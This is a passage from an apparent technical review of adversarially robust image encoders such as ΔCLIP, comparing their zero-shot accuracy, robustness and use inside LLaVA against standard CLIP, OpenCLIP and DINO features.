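Wang and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model, ΔCLIP, adversarially from scratch on DataComp-1B, a very large collection of captioned web images, rather than fine-tuning on ImageNet. The attacks altered each image so that it matched the wrong captions, and the encoder learned to match it to the right one. To reduce computation, they began with 112 by 112 pixel images and two attack steps, and ended with 336 by 336 pixel images and four steps. Training still took about a week on a large cluster of TPUs, Google's machine-learning processors.

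The table compares ΔCLIP with two standard models. OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP. Accuracy is zero-shot, on unattacked images, in per cent.

| Test | OpenAI's CLIP | OpenCLIP | ΔCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6 | 72.8 | 74.8 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.9 | 65.4 | 66.7 |
| ObjectNet | 71.7 | 59.9 | 63.3 |
| ImageNet-A | 77.5 | 46.5 | 46.1 |
| ImageNet-R | 89.1 | 84.9 | 91.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 61.0 | 59.6 | 68.3 |
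| Cars | 79.4 | 89.6 | 91.7 |
| EuroSAT | 61.4 | 62.3 | 37.8 |

ΔCLIP did best on both tests of new styles and was also far more resistant to attacks, with 60.0% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks of 4/255. A robust encoder can therefore be competitive on clean images, but this result doesn't show that adversarial training improved the features, because ΔCLIP is also a larger network with different training images and partly machine-written captions. Testing that would require a standard model of the same size trained on the same data. The gap on ImageNet-A may come from OpenAI's private training data, since OpenCLIP has the same gap, but the data cannot explain the loss of more than 20 points on EuroSAT.

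ΔCLIP also works as the image encoder in LLaVA, which answers questions about images by passing CLIP's embeddings to a language model. On the VQAv2 question set, LLaVA scored 75.9% with ΔCLIP, 76.6% with the original CLIP and 67.8% with FARE at 4/255. Training the encoder adversarially from the start therefore avoided most of the drop in accuracy seen with FARE, but did not improve on standard features.

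### Comparison with the strongest standard features

The clearest gains from adversarial training date from 2020 and come from networks trained on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs. Standard features have improved greatly since then. The original CLIP classifies about 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly without using any CIFAR-10 labels. This matches the best adversarially trained ImageNet features with a final layer fitted to all 50,000 labelled images. On Cars, CLIP's zero-shot accuracy is 26 points higher than the best result Salman and colleagues obtained with fixed features. Zero-shot CLIP does worse on Aircraft and Flowers, where labelled examples still help a great deal.

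*DINOv3* (2025) describes a newer family of networks trained without labels or adversarial training. With a final layer fitted to ImageNet, they beat DINOv2 by about 10 points on ImageNet-R, 6 on ImageNet-Sketch and 13 on ObjectNet. A robust version would have to match these features on clean images before its resistance to blur or small changes could make it the better starting point. So far, FARE and TeCoA have made CLIP perform worse on clean images.

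Robust features have an advantage in judging whether images look alike. In one common test, people see a reference image and two alternatives and choose the one closer to the reference. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) reports that CLIP encoders fine-tuned with TeCoA or FARE agreed with people 3 to 7% more often than the original encoders, on unattacked images and without further training. Robust versions of DINO also improved on the originals. Adversarial training suits this task because it makes features less sensitive to changes too small to see, which hardly affect a person's judgement.

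Adversarially trained features are also a better starting point when the new classifier must resist attacks. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranked combinations of pretrained network and training loss for fitting a robust final layer, and the top eight all used networks trained adversarially on ImageNet. *Robust Fine-Tuning from Non-Robust Pretrained Models* (2025) found that adversarially fine-tuning a standard network on the new task sometimes left clean accuracy below 5%.

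It is still difficult to make a pretrained model robust without losing clean accuracy. *What Makes VLMs Robust?* (2026) calls this a critical open problem for models that combine images and text, and proposes R-Adapt, which makes such models more robust with little effect on their clean performance. More data may not fully remove the loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) shows theoretically that adversarial pretraining can lower clean accuracy on new tasks even with unlimited data. It studies a simplified transformer that classifies points drawn from Gaussian distributions, so the size of the effect in an image encoder is unknown.
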